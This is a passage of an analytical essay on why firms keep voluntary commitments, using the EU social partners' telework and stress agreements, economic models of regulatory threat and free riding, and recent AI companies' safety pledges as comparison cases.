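# Voluntary industry commitments: what predicts follow-through, from EU social-partner agreements to AI safety pledges

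## What these commitments are and how the EU agreements work

A voluntary industry commitment is a public promise by companies or their associations to do something the law does not require. Some are a single company's policy, while others are agreements that competitors sign together, often after a government has indicated that it is monitoring them. Usually no court or inspector can make a signatory keep the promise.

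The European Union has an unusually long record of voluntary commitments. Since 2002 the EU's social partners, the organisations that represent employers and workers in negotiations, have signed six economy-wide agreements that no EU law enforces. The signatories for employers are BusinessEurope (formerly UNICE) and two other federations, one for small firms and one for public-service employers. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) signs for workers. The members of these bodies are mostly national federations, not firms, so the signatories are two or three organisational levels removed from any workplace. In 2023, makers of advanced AI systems began making roughly similar promises about testing their models for dangers and telling others what they find.

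The European texts are usually called autonomous agreements. The European Commission's *Report on the implementation of the European social partners’ Framework Agreement* (2011), which deals with work-related stress, defines one as an agreement "that is not a legal instrument" and that the signatories' members must implement in the way customary in their own countries.

### What counts as keeping the promise

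Follow-through is what signatories and their members do after signing. It has four levels, and whether a signatory kept its word depends a good deal on which level one looks at. The example for each level concerns telework, the subject of the first agreement. The first two examples come from an earlier evaluation, the European Commission's *Report on the implementation of the European social partners' Framework Agreement* (2008), and the other two are invented.

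- A formal measure: in July 2005 three Austrian employers' organisations published guidelines on telework.
- A report on it: by 2006 national employers and unions in 23 countries had sent Brussels a joint account of what they had done.
- A change in practice: an employer who used to leave home workers to buy their own equipment starts to supply it.
- A change in outcomes: teleworkers end up with as much training as their colleagues in the office.

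Each of these can happen without the others. A federation can publish guidelines that no employer reads, and a firm can change its habits without anybody reporting it. On the same scale, an AI developer can publish a safety policy, publish test results under it, and hold back a model because of those results, with the hope that fewer accidents follow. Evidence tends to get thinner further along the scale, because changes in workplaces are harder to measure than published documents.

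Additionality is the part of a change that would not have happened without the commitment, and it is harder to establish than any of the four levels. Home-based telework in Europe rose from 5% of the workforce in 2000 to 8% in 2005, according to survey figures in the Commission's 2008 report, and the partners signed their agreement between those dates. But the earlier figure counts people in 15 countries who worked from home at least a quarter of the time, while the later one counts people in 27 countries who did so at least occasionally. Some of the rise may come from the change of question. Even a rise measured consistently would be weak evidence that the agreement had an effect, since the Commission had noticed before negotiations began that telework was growing because of new technology. The case for additionality is stronger for formal measures, because countries had hardly any laws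 or collective agreements on telework before 2002, with a few exceptions such as Denmark and Ireland.

### From consultation to signature

The procedure comes from Articles 154 and 155 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which were Articles 138 and 139 of an earlier treaty when the partners negotiated on telework. Under Article 154 (EUR-Lex, *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union*, 2012), the European Commission, the EU executive that proposes its laws, must consult employers and unions twice before it proposes anything in social policy. It asks first about the possible direction of EU action and then, if it still thinks action advisable, about the content of the proposal. The partners can respond with an opinion or a recommendation. They can also tell the Commission that they would rather negotiate the matter themselves. If they do,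 they have nine months, unless they and the Commission agree on more.

The telework agreement began with a first Commission consultation, opened on 20 June 2000, on modernising employment relations, in which telework was one of four points. The second consultation, on 16 March 2001, dealt with telework alone. In it the Commission listed twelve matters that any EU rules ought to cover, including the worker's right to return to the office, the employer's share of the costs, privacy and trade union rights. On 20 September 2001 the partners announced that they would negotiate and that their own members would carry out any agreement. The talks took eight months, and the partners signed the agreement on 16 July 2002, after each side's decision-making bodies had approved the draft. The Commission had in effect set the agenda, and it later judged that the agreement covered its main concerns.

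Once the partners choose to negotiate, the Commission puts its own legislative plans on hold. It set out this position in a policy paper of August 2004, which Eurofound, the EU's research agency for working life, summarised in *Commission issues social dialogue Communication* (2004). Article 154 does not state it. Because such a negotiation stops a possible law, the Commission added that it would itself monitor the resulting agreement and would consider proposing legislation if the agreement did not meet the EU's objectives.

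Article 155 of the Treaty then provides two ways to implement a finished agreement. If the subject falls within the EU's social policy powers, the signatories can jointly request a decision by the Council, in which national ministers vote on a proposal from the Commission. In practice the result has been a directive, which every member state must turn into national law. Agreements on parental leave, part-time work and fixed-term work all became directives in the 1990s.

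However, the partners cannot insist on this. On 2 September 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against the European Federation of Public Service Unions, which had wanted the Commission to send an agreement to the Council. The employment-law alliance L&E Global (2021) summarized the judgment as meaning that the partners can request legislation but are not entitled to it.

Alternatively, the partners can implement the agreement themselves, through what the Treaty calls the "procedures and practices specific to management and labour". Such an autonomous agreement does not become EU law, and according to the study *European Social Dialogue*, there appears to be very little scope for punishing inaction through the courts. The partners may also open negotiations on their own initiative, without the Commission consulting them. There is then no legislative plan to put on hold, so one source of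 pressure is missing from the start.

The Commission never expected this second route to produce uniform results. In the 2004 paper, it preferred a Council decision wherever rules had to be the same in every country and cover everyone, and it ruled out using autonomous agreements to revise existing directives.

### Clause 12 and what it leaves out

The telework agreement's last clause, number 12, covers what happens after signature. The national members of the signatory organisations "shall" implement the agreement within three years, which meant by July 2005. They report on what they have done to an ad hoc group that the signatories set up, which prepares a joint report within four years of signature. National members can refer questions about the text to the signatories. After five years, the signatories review the agreement only if one of them asks.

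Clause 12 was fairly precise for its time. The Commission complained in its 2004 paper that many texts from the European partners had "imprecise and vague follow-up provisions", but clause 12 at least gives dates, lists who must act, and requires a document at the end.

The clause provides no sanction or follow-up procedure for a member that does nothing. Nobody has to write to the member, ask for its reasons or set it a new date. Members report on their own conduct and have to describe only the "actions of implementation taken", so a national federation could satisfy the clause completely without anyone finding out whether a single employer had changed anything.

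The obligation is also legally a little odd, because the opening clause describes the text as a "voluntary Agreement" while clause 12 uses the language of duty. The European Commission reconciled the two by arguing that national members had accepted responsibility when their European organisations approved the text through their internal procedures. That may be right about how federations work, but it leaves teleworkers with no one to complain to in countries where the agreement was not implemented.

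The gap became clear at the first deadline. The European partners asked their members for reports in March 2006 and published the joint report that October, without final contributions from Cyprus, Estonia, Lithuania and Slovakia. The Commission pointed out that the partners did not address what would happen in countries where implementation was missing or unreported. ETUC had signed the agreement and was satisfied with the report, but repeatedly said that the report covered the process and that someone still had to assess the impact.

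Clause 12 also lets each country choose the form of implementation, called the implementing instrument. For telework, employers and unions in France, Belgium and Italy concluded national collective agreements, which are contracts between their organisations about working conditions. Those in Finland and Spain made recommendations to lower-level negotiators. The British partners wrote guidelines for companies, the German partners issued a joint declaration, and Poland and Hungary passed legislation.

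These instruments differ a great deal in whom they bind. British guidelines bound nobody. The Italian agreement bound the organisations that signed it and their members. In France and Belgium the government used extension, a decision that makes a collective agreement binding on all employers, including those that did not sign. Without extension, a firm outside the employers' federation can carry on as before. *EU Commission must restore social partner autonomy*, from the service workers' federation UNI Europa, treats this as a basic weakness of autonomous agreements, because firms that stay outside can undercut the ones that comply. UNI Europa has an interest in the argument, since it wants more agreements to become law, but the point about coverage holds whichever route one prefers.

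### The six agreements

The partners have used the autonomous route six times at cross-industry level.

| Agreement | Signed | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Telework | July 2002 | Equal treatment, equipment, safety and privacy for employees who regularly work away from the employer's premises |
| Work-related stress | October 2004 | Ways for employers and workers to identify, prevent and manage stress that comes from work |
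| Harassment and violence at work | April 2007 | Company statements against both, and procedures for handling complaints |
| Inclusive labour markets | March 2010 | Help for people who have trouble entering, returning to or staying in work |
| Active ageing and an inter-generational approach | March 2017 | Keeping older workers healthy and in work, and passing skills between generations |
| Digitalisation | June 2020 | Digital skills, connecting and disconnecting, AI at work, and surveillance |

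A similar 2006 agreement deals with crystalline silica, a dust that damages the lungs. The table leaves it out because it covers only the industries that produce or use the material.

Under the most recent agreement, on digitalisation, the partners publish a joint report every year, unlike under the telework agreement. *Framework agreement on digitalisation*, a summary by the EU's workplace safety agency (EU-OSHA), lists the principle that humans stay in control of AI systems at work as one of the agreement's four main topics. That principle concerns employers who use AI, not the companies that build the most powerful models.

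### The AI commitments

Those companies have made their own promises, and four sets of them matter most.

- White House commitments, July 2023: seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, promised the Biden administration to test their models for dangers, guard them against theft and share information about risks.
- Seoul commitments, May 2024: sixteen companies promised, at an international summit in South Korea, to publish rules for handling severe risks from their most advanced models.
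- Company safety frameworks, from September 2023: these are each developer's published rules for testing models for dangerous capabilities and for what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published the first.
- White House accord, September 2026: six companies signed a one-page text on internal controls and outside audits, which President Trump called "morally binding".

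The last of these is still being developed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described it as formalising self-regulation, and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, noted that nobody had announced any means of enforcing it. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reported that the companies agreed on first deadlines in December 2026 but that the pledges remain voluntary.

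The telework guidelines and the pledges to test AI models for dangerous capabilities cover different subjects but are constructed similarly. In both cases, the signatories promised action that no statute required at the time, kept control of most of the details, and did so while a government was deciding whether to legislate. Some omissions are also similar. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, observed that in 2023 the companies promised to test their models but did not explain how the results would affect decisions to release them. Clause 12 of the telework agreement creates a duty to report but sets no consequence for a bad report.

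The EU agreements also make it possible to compare how the same promise was carried out in different settings. Employers and unions in more than two dozen countries received the same text with the same deadline, and officials and researchers later examined what each had done with it. The countries differed in many ways at once, so this is not an experiment. The AI commitments do not yet allow a similar comparison because they are only a few years old, come from a handful of companies and have changed along the way.

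Two differences between the EU agreements and the AI commitments could make the comparison misleading. A European federation signs on behalf of national members it cannot command, whereas an AI developer signs for itself and could act immediately. Employers in the EU also negotiate with trade unions, which have members in many of the workplaces concerned and their own reason to notice when nothing happens. No equivalent body negotiated the AI commitments or signed them alongside the companies.

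## Why a company would keep a promise nobody can enforce

Keeping a promise usually costs money, and a firm that breaks an unenforceable one pays no fine. Much of the theory about why firms sometimes keep such promises anyway comes from research on pollution, because governments and industries signed hundreds of voluntary environmental agreements from the early 1990s onwards. Firms may fear a new law if they don't keep the promise, or they may keep it only as long as their competitors do. They may want the reputation of belonging to a scheme. Some are also more able than others to do what they promised. These explanations lead to different predictions about which firms will keep a promise and when they will stop.

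### The threat of law

The threat of law is the prospect that government will legislate if the voluntary commitment fails. Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, built the best-known model of it. A regulator offers a polluting firm a deal. If the firm refuses, the legislature passes a law with probability p, and the law would cost the firm L. Refusing therefore costs the firm p × L on average. As Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, set out the condition, a firm that has done nothing beforehand accepts a voluntary measure costing c only if

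c ≤ p × L

Suppose a law would cost a firm €100 million, and the firm thinks the law has a 40% chance of passing. The firm will accept any voluntary measure that costs up to €40 million to avoid it, so it signs a deal that costs €30 million. Then an election cuts the chance of a law to 10%, and the most the firm would now accept is €10 million. The firm may have been sincere when it signed, but keeping the deal now costs €20 million more than the risk it avoids, so the firm has good reason to stop if it can do so without a penalty.

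The example assumes that the firm still has most of the 30 to pay. If it has already spent the money on a filter or new software, dropping the promise saves nothing. When a threat fades, firms should therefore be more likely to keep promises that required a one-off investment than promises with recurring costs such as staff, inspections or product delays.

*Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), which used an earlier version of the model, showed that a single firm and a regulator can always find a deal that suits both, and that the deal generally cuts pollution more when a law is more likely. This is because both sides prefer a certain, moderate result to a gamble. Suppose removing q units of pollution costs q squared, and the law would require removing 10 units, at a cost of 100. If the probability of the law, p, is 0.4, the law removes 4 units on average, while the firm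 would pay up to 40 to avoid it, which is enough to remove 6.3 units for certain. Any cut between 4 and 6.3 units suits both the firm and a regulator who looks only at the average amount removed. If p is 0.1, the range is 1 to 3.2 units, so a deal still exists but achieves much less. The existence of a voluntary agreement is therefore poor evidence that anyone took the threat of a law seriously, and its terms are more informative.

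Segerson and Miceli treated p, the chance that a law passes, as fixed. In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, the regulator has to work to get a law passed, by gathering evidence and persuading legislators, and works less hard if the firm has already cleaned up a little, because a law would then achieve less. A firm can therefore lower p on purpose. This is a bit uncomfortable for anyone who welcomes unilateral pledges, such as an AI developer's own safety framework. In the model, an early pledge leaves society better off if the regulator can only legislate, but worse off if the regulator goes on to negotiate an agreement, because the pledge has weakened the threat behind the negotiation. If the regulator can influence how strict the law is but not its chance of passing, the pledge doesn't affect welfare. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, described a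 similar tactic aimed at consumers, who may not bother to organise politically if firms have already restrained themselves.

A firm may also make a promise it never intends to keep. Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, modelled deals in which the only punishment for a breach is a law that arrives later. A firm that cares little about later costs may sign just to postpone the law. To add this delay to the example, suppose the firm counts a cost of 100 some years away as 50 today. With p at 0.4, it will keep a promise only if doing so costs no more than 20, though it may well sign a more demanding one. In one version of the model, the regulator does not know how much each firm cares about the future, so it cannot tell in advance which signatories are stalling.

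Political scientists who study the EU use the term "shadow of hierarchy" for the same mechanism, in which private parties regulate themselves under an authority that could impose a rule. Héritier and Eckert (2008), in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, compared environmental self-regulation in two European industries. The threat of legislation made firms willing to regulate themselves, but once they had headed off the law, the threat put little pressure on them to implement their commitments. The two industries then performed differently, which Héritier and Eckert attributed to different market incentives. The threat may therefore explain why firms sign commitments better than it explains whether they keep them. Once a commitment has prevented a law, firms have less reason to keep it, unless legislation remains an option.

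Smismans applied the idea to employers and unions in *The European Social Dialogue in the Shadow of Hierarchy*. European employers have no particular interest in EU social rules, and unions can hardly organise a strike across the continent, so employers had little reason to bargain unless the alternative was a stricter law. Employers noticed this pressure, and some resented it. Two weeks after the two sides put work-related stress in their own work programme, the Commission opened a formal consultation on it, which an employers' representative called "a stab in the back of the social dialogue".

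Smismans found that the partners made firmer commitments when public action was more likely. After the EU grew to 27 countries, many of the new members saw no value in more EU social legislation, so the threat of it faded and the partners stopped signing agreements meant to become directives. That is roughly p falling from 0.4 to 0.1, although the change was in the kind of agreement they signed, not in whether they kept old ones. The evidence is a pattern across a small number of agreements, with no separate measure of the threat's strength. *Explaining the deadlock of the European social dialogue* (2022), a game-theoretic study of two agreements, reached the compatible result that the chance of a binding agreement depended on how strong and how changeable the threat of legislation was, but also on how complex the issue was and how much the partners' reputations were at risk.

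### Free riding

A law usually applies to a whole industry, so every firm benefits when the industry avoids one, including firms that did nothing to help. The table below shows this problem for two firms, A and B, with invented numbers. Keeping the promise costs a firm 3 and gives both firms a benefit of 2 each, for example through public trust in the industry. A's result comes first in each pair.

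| What the firms do | No monitoring | Expected penalty of 2 for a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the promise | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| A keeps it, B breaks it | −1, 2 | −1, 0 |
| A breaks it, B keeps it | 2, −1 | 0, −1 |
| Both break it | 0, 0 | −2, −2 |

Without monitoring, A does better by breaking the promise whatever B does. It gets 2 instead of 1 if B keeps the promise, and 0 instead of −1 if B breaks it. The same is true for B, so both break the promise and get 0, although each would have got 1 if both had kept it.

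Monitoring solves this if the expected penalty for a breach is more than 1. In the right-hand column, an outsider catches half of all breaches, and each caught breach costs the firm 4 in lost business. The expected penalty is therefore 2, so each firm does better by keeping the promise, whatever the other firm does. If the outsider catches only a fifth of breaches, the expected penalty falls to 0.8 and both firms go back to breaking the promise.

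Conditional promises ("we will if you will") work differently. If each firm could see the other's conduct at once and match it, the two middle rows would disappear and the firms would choose between 1 and 0. In practice, each firm learns what the other did only later. Suppose they face the choice every year, and each stops keeping its promise for good once it sees the other cheat. A firm that cheats gets 2 in the first year and nothing afterwards, while a firm that keeps its word gets 1 every year. Keeping the promise is the better choice if the firm values next year's result at least half as much as this year's. If cheating stays hidden for two years, the threshold rises from half to about seven tenths.

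Conditional promises need monitoring too, and they work badly where firms believe the next year or two will decide who wins the market. Some AI safety frameworks contain conditional promises of this kind, in competitor clauses that let a developer relax a safeguard if rivals do not have the same one.

Free riding does not always make an agreement fail. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, worked through a case in which two identical firms each emit 10 units of pollution and earn $100. The regulator wants to reduce total emissions from 20 units to 16 and will tax both firms at $4 a unit if they do not meet that target voluntarily. If only one firm takes part, it has to make the whole 4-unit cut.

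| | B takes part | B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| A takes part | 96, 96 | 84, 100 |
| A stays out | 100, 84 | 64, 64 |

If both stay out, the tax leaves each with 64. A firm that expects the other to stay out therefore does best to make the whole cut itself and keep 84, while the other earns 100. The industry still meets the target even though one firm free-rides, but the two firms earn 184 in total, compared with 192 if they share the cut. With a stricter target of 12 units, a lone participant earns only 36, no more than under the tax, and it also becomes possible that neither firm takes part.

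Uneven participation is therefore weak evidence that a commitment has failed, at least where contributions add up, as pollution cuts do. Some AI promises work differently, because if one developer lets a dangerous model be stolen, its competitors cannot undo the harm by protecting their own models.

Dawson and Segerson also cite a 1997 European Environment Agency survey, which found that agreements run through trade associations tended to have a lot of free riding by small and medium-sized firms. The EU social partners' agreements all run through associations.

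### Reputation as a club good

Some customers, investors and neighbours would reward a firm for behaving well, but they cannot see how it behaves and have little reason to believe its own reports. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash argue that a voluntary programme can solve this by working as a club. The main burden of membership is meeting the programme's standards, and in return members can use its name. The theory goes back to the economist James Buchanan, who in 1965 analysed goods, such as golf courses, that many people can enjoy at once but that non-members can be kept from using.

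Potoski and Prakash's main example is ISO 14001, an international standard for how a site manages its effects on the environment. In 2005, when they wrote, a firm paid between $25,000 and more than $100,000 to set up the required system at one site and have an outsider audit it. A firm could adopt the same practices without joining, but outsiders would have only its word that it had done so.

If enough companies join a standard and then ignore it, outsiders stop trusting its name, and the companies that comply lose the benefit they joined for. *Green Clubs*, a later review by Potoski and Prakash (2013), lists three "swords" against such shirking: external audits, disclosure of information and sanctions.

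Strict standards make a club's name more valuable but deter firms from joining. In *Government Clubs*, Coglianese and Nash found that the government-run programmes with the largest regulatory rewards tended to have the fewest members, and attributed this to how agencies design them. A club that every firm has joined, however, does little to distinguish the better firms. A club also needs an audience that cares, since firms gain nothing from complying if customers never hear of it. A sponsor that has built a good reputation on strict rules can quietly weaken them, because reputations change slowly.

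By these standards, the telework agreement is barely a club. It gives employers no label to display, and clause 12 provides no audit, disclosure or sanction for individual firms. The AI commitments come closer, since the public knows which companies signed. The reputational value of signing depends on whether outsiders can tell which companies complied.

### Capacity and internal advocates

Potoski and Prakash point out that some firms fail to comply because they lack the knowledge or staff, not by choice as this section has assumed so far. This is especially true of small firms that joined because a large customer expected it. They make a similar distinction in a 2005 paper about breaches of environmental law. An outside audit can deter deliberate breaches, and a good management system can correct those caused by ignorance. A remedy aimed at the wrong cause is unlikely to work well. A sanction,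 for example, does not teach a firm how to comply.

A company may need to hire people to keep its promise. Potoski and Prakash mention that Baxter and Eli Lilly, two health-care companies, hired additional staff to handle the paperwork and management for ISO 14001. Such staff may become internal advocates, because their jobs give them a reason to bring up the promise when a manager would rather forget it. If so, follow-through should depend on whether a specific person is responsible for it, and should suffer when that person leaves. This idea is less precise than the economic models and harder to test.

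Capacity matters for federations as well. Smismans questioned whether the national members of the European organisations had the resources even to report. The federations in the four countries that sent no final contribution to the telework report may have been indifferent, or may have lacked the staff to write one.

### Firms may sign what they already do

The main objection is that firms promise to do what they already do. They would then follow through very well, but the promises would change almost nothing about their conduct. Potoski and Prakash accept this and give a programme no credit for what firms would do for private benefit alone.

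Glachant answers the objection for commitments made under a threat. Firms join because the scheme costs less than the law would, though it may still be expensive. That seems right when the threat is serious. But when p is 0.1 in the earlier example, the firm accepts nothing costing more than 10, and as p approaches zero it accepts only free measures. When the threat is weak, the bargaining model therefore predicts the same undemanding promises as the objection.

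A promise to continue an existing practice can still matter later. A company may test its products today because testing is cheap, and the promise makes a difference only once a test would delay a launch. An evaluation in the first year would miss that effect.

### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | What one should see | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat of law | Follow-through falls among most signatories at about the same time when a law becomes unlikely, and recurring costs go first | Firms keep costly promises for years after the prospect of a law has gone |
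| Free riding | Firms stop after a rival stops, and do better where they can observe one another | Firms carry on although rivals cheat openly and without consequence |
| Club reputation | Schemes with audits, disclosure and sanctions do better, especially where customers care | Unaudited schemes do as well as audited ones |
| Capacity and advocates | Well-staffed organisations do more, failures cluster in the difficult parts, and training helps | Well-resourced firms fail as often as small ones, and on easy tasks |
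| Firms sign what they already do | Signatories behave the same before and after signing | Signatories change after signing and similar non-signatories do not |

Some observations fit several explanations. A scandal makes a law more likely and also makes a good reputation more valuable, so better conduct afterwards supports both explanations. Cases where only one thing changed are more useful, such as an election that ended the prospect of a law while customers and rivals stayed as they were, or a scheme that introduced audits in a year when little else changed.

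The chance of a directive was the same for every member state, so it cannot by itself explain why some countries acted on the EU agreements and others did not. Employers' incentives could still have differed, because a directive would have cost them more where national law was weakest, and national governments could make threats of their own. If neither explains the differences, the unions and the capacity of the federations are the obvious places to look.

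## What official evaluations of the EU agreements found

The European Commission published evaluations of the telework agreement in 2008, the stress agreement in 2011 and the harassment agreement in 2016. For the first two, it relied mainly on documents, especially reports by national employers and unions, and on governments' answers to its questionnaires. It therefore learned much more about what each country had adopted than about whether any workplace had changed.

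### Telework: 23 of 29 countries adopted something

To evaluate the telework agreement, the European Commission drew on the European social partners' joint report of October 2006 and the national reports behind it. It also used a questionnaire it sent to governments in March 2007, news from Eurofound's national correspondents, and a study by labour relations scholar Jelle Visser of the University of Amsterdam. It compared the national texts with the twelve matters it had listed in 2001. It did not survey employers or teleworkers about the agreement.

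The table condenses its classification of the 27 EU members of the time, plus Iceland and Norway.

| Kind of instrument | Countries | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Binding collective agreement | Belgium, Denmark, France, Greece, Iceland, Italy, Luxembourg | 7 |
| Non-binding recommendation, guideline or declaration | Austria, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Sweden, United Kingdom | 10 |
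| Legislation | Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland, Portugal, Slovakia, Slovenia | 6 |
| Nothing yet, or no information | Bulgaria, Cyprus, Estonia, Lithuania, Malta, Romania | 6 |

The Commission qualified some of this in its own notes. It was unsure of the legal status of the Greek and Icelandic agreements. In Austria only the employers issued guidelines, and talks with the unions on a common procedure failed. Irish employers and unions agreed on a revised code of practice in December 2004, but never signed or published it because they could not agree on who represented public employers. The Czech and Slovenian laws covered only part of the agreement. Excluding four of these six countries lowers the total from 23 to 19.

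The laws are also rather weak evidence that the signatories' members kept their promise. Poland's law was the only one developed from a text that employers and unions had drafted together. The Hungarian government proposed its own law, with the partners' support, because it thought collective agreements would reach too few workers. Slovakia's government acted although Slovak employers and unions had reported nothing. In Portugal the employers opposed legislating on telework, and the partners took no joint initiative. Teleworkers in these countries gained rules, but governments did much of the work that clause 12 had assigned to federations.

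In a few places, the partners presented existing agreements as implementation of the European one. Danish local government employers and unions had a telework agreement dating from 1997, five years before the European partners signed theirs. In November 2005, they added an article stating that it implemented the European agreement.

Clause 12 set July 2005 as the deadline, and the dates in the Commission's country entries suggest that binding texts took longer to produce. Seven of the ten countries with non-binding texts had one by then. Of the seven countries with binding agreements, only Italy had finished. Denmark had some of its sectoral agreements in place, and the French partners missed the date by three days. An evaluation at the three-year mark would therefore have made the countries with non-binding texts, the weakest instruments, look the most reliable.

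The deadline for reporting may have prompted some action too. The European partners made their request in March 2006, and the working group that collected the national reports met on 16 May. Between the two, the Greek and Latvian partners signed their texts on 12 April and the Icelandic partners signed on 5 May. The timing fits this explanation, but three signings are weak evidence, and the Greek text was part of a broader national agreement for 2006–07 that the partners may have been due to conclude anyway.

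### What happened after publication

In August 2003, British employers and unions published *Telework Guidance*, a brochure that quotes most of the European agreement and adds practical advice. They promoted it through newsletters, websites and meetings, and the government also published it. Feedback from their members was positive, but the Commission found no information on whether any company had used it.

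British employers and unions do not negotiate economy-wide agreements, so a joint text like the brochure was unusual, and the Commission listed it among "promising innovative practices". The Commission also wrote that coverage was incomplete and left important sectors and professions without sufficient protection. Both judgements seem fair, since a federation can do more than anyone in its country expected without improving the situation of most workers.

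In Sweden, take-up differed between the private and public sectors. In May 2003 the national employers' organisations and unions adopted common guidelines, which industry-level negotiators were supposed to take up. Research that the Commission cited found that few private branches had done so. Some saw no need for rules, and in others the subject never arose. In the public sector, however, all the main agreements for municipalities and county councils referred to the European text after the 2005 bargaining round. The Commission did not explain the difference. Some public employers already had telework provisions that needed only an update, so capacity and existing practice are both possible reasons.

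Norwegian unions asked for a binding national agreement but settled for non-binding guidelines when they could not persuade the employers. Dutch employers and unions used a non-binding joint recommendation, their usual tool, which is meant to make legislation unnecessary. The Commission called the record of such recommendations mixed, since people at lower levels had not always followed them and stricter laws had sometimes come later.

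### Why the Commission still called it a success

The Commission concluded that implementation "may be considered a success", for three main reasons. The European text covered nearly everything on its list of twelve matters, though it dealt only indirectly with who should have access to telework. Most national texts repeated the main principles, including equal treatment and the employer's responsibility for equipment. The Commission also credited the agreement with starting the discussion of telework in most countries, because so few rules on it had existed before 2002.

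All three grounds concern texts and talks rather than practice, and the Commission admitted that the full effect on workers was difficult to assess. It also adjusted its standard to the type of instrument, judging the results "given the objectives and scope of autonomous agreements". It would probably not have judged a directive as favourably if six countries were still missing three years after the deadline.

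The Commission also had a stake in the result. It had promised in 2004 to consider legislation if an autonomous agreement fell short, so by finding failure it would have reopened a subject it had closed. Nothing suggests that this decided the outcome, but it is a reason to give its judgment of "success" less weight than the country entries.

In June 2022 the European partners agreed to renegotiate the telework agreement together with a right to disconnect, and this time they wanted a directive to make the result binding. The employers' federations had therefore accepted, at least as an aim, a binding law on the subject of the voluntary route's first success. Talks began that October and broke down in November 2023. The Commission then took over and consulted both sides under Article 154, first in April 2024 and again in July 2025.

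### Work-related stress: a broader count and a harsher verdict

When the Commission opened consultations on stress in 2002, it wanted a minimum level of protection for all workers in the EU. The partners' agreement of October 2004 aimed more modestly to raise awareness and give employers and workers a framework for finding and dealing with problems. Its follow-up clause was somewhat stricter than the one in the telework agreement. Members had to supply information for an annual table for three years before the full report, and the Commission thought this gave them a reason to act earlier.

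The European Commission's 2011 evaluation drew on the European social partners' own report, *Implementation of the European autonomous framework agreement on work-related stress* (2008). It also used government replies from early 2010, information from Eurofound's correspondents, a study by outside experts and some academic research. The Commission warned that the quality of information varied from country to country.

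The Commission's counting rule was unusually generous. It included every known agreement, law or tool that served the EU agreement's aims, even those that predated 2004 or that the EU agreement hadn't led to. Belgium therefore got credit for a collective agreement from 1999. The rule sensibly avoids penalizing countries that already protected their workers well and had little left to do. But it also makes the totals almost useless as evidence of what the EU agreement added.

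The 2008 telework evaluation and the 2011 stress evaluation are hard to compare because the Commission treated existing law differently in each. Lithuania's government told the Commission that existing rules on homeworking covered teleworkers, but the Commission still classified the country as "no implementation". For stress, it classified Bulgaria and Estonia under legislation because their older laws mentioned psychological risks, although employers and unions in both countries had reported nothing. Part of the apparent progress between 2008 and 2011 comes from this change of method.

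The headline figures need some unpacking.

| What the Commission counted | Number | What the number contains |
|---|---|---|
| Countries where the agreement started or sped up dialogue | 12 | Eleven EU members and Norway |
| Countries that amended their law afterwards | 7 | Belgium, Hungary, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Portugal, Slovakia |
| Countries with binding national collective agreements | 5 | Denmark (public sector only), France, Greece, Italy, Romania |
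| Countries with rules in law or a binding agreement | 19 | Seventeen EU members, Iceland and Norway |
| Countries where partners had not fully used the agreement's potential to raise awareness | 12 | Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Greece, Hungary, Italy, Lithuania, Malta, Poland, Romania, Slovakia, Slovenia |

The Commission wrongly called the twelve countries in the first row "Member States", an error that Eurofound's *Success of stress agreement is ‘uneven’* (2011) corrected in its list of countries. Agence Europe's *Implementation of framework agreement on stress at work* (2011) reported that 19 member states now had legislation or binding agreements on stress or other psychological risks. Two of the 19 are outside the EU, and the wording makes the rules sound new. Seven of them (Bulgaria, Estonia, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and the United Kingdom) neither amended their law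 after the agreement nor concluded a binding national agreement to carry it out. The British rules were court decisions that treated stress as a health risk. In the other twelve countries, binding measures followed the agreement, but the evidence does not show that the agreement caused them.

Four of the five countries with binding national agreements, all but Denmark, are also among the twelve where the partners had done too little to raise awareness. Evidently, an agreement can bind every employer even where federations make little effort to tell employers about it.

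### Binding texts and joint effort

The Commission sorted countries by the kind of instrument they had and by how hard employers and unions had worked together to promote it. The table below uses the same instrument categories but measures effort only by whether a country is on the list of twelve.

| Kind of instrument | Not on the list of twelve | On the list of twelve |
|---|---|---|
| National collective agreement, or joint action based on an explicit law | Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, United Kingdom | France, Greece, Italy, Romania |
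| Non-binding text under general safety law | Austria, Czech Republic, Germany, Ireland, Luxembourg, Spain | none |
| Mainly legislation | Latvia, Portugal | Bulgaria, Estonia, Hungary, Lithuania, Slovakia |
| No action, or a declaration with little follow-up | Cyprus | Malta, Poland, Slovenia |

The list includes five of the seven countries that relied mainly on legislation and none of the six that relied on a non-binding text. This fits the Commission's claim that substantial joint effort "may even offset the lack of a binding agreement and limited coverage". The claim is attractive to people who design voluntary commitments, because it is easier to ask for effort than for a binding agreement.

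However, the evidence for it is thin. The Commission judged effort largely from what it had received, so partners who reported little tended to look inactive. It named six countries whose partners had sent no final report on stress, and all six are among the twelve. Its classification of Germany also looks lenient. Gute Arbeit's *EU-Sozialpartnervereinbarung Stress am Arbeitsplatz* (2011), an article in a German trade union magazine, quoted the Commission as placing Germany and the Czech Republic among the countries where results had fallen short of expectations. The article complained that the Commission had credited Germany with the work of its accident insurers, which are run jointly by employers and workers, although the insurers mostly did not refer to the agreement. In an annex on workplace survey data, the Commission itself saw little effect so far in Austria and Spain, two of its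 main examples of strong joint effort behind a non-binding text.

The Commission found that implementation suffered where employers and unions would not jointly accept that stress was a workplace risk, or did little together to publicise the agreement. This suggests that joint effort is necessary in many countries, but it doesn't show that joint effort can replace legal force.

### Coverage, authority and the subject itself

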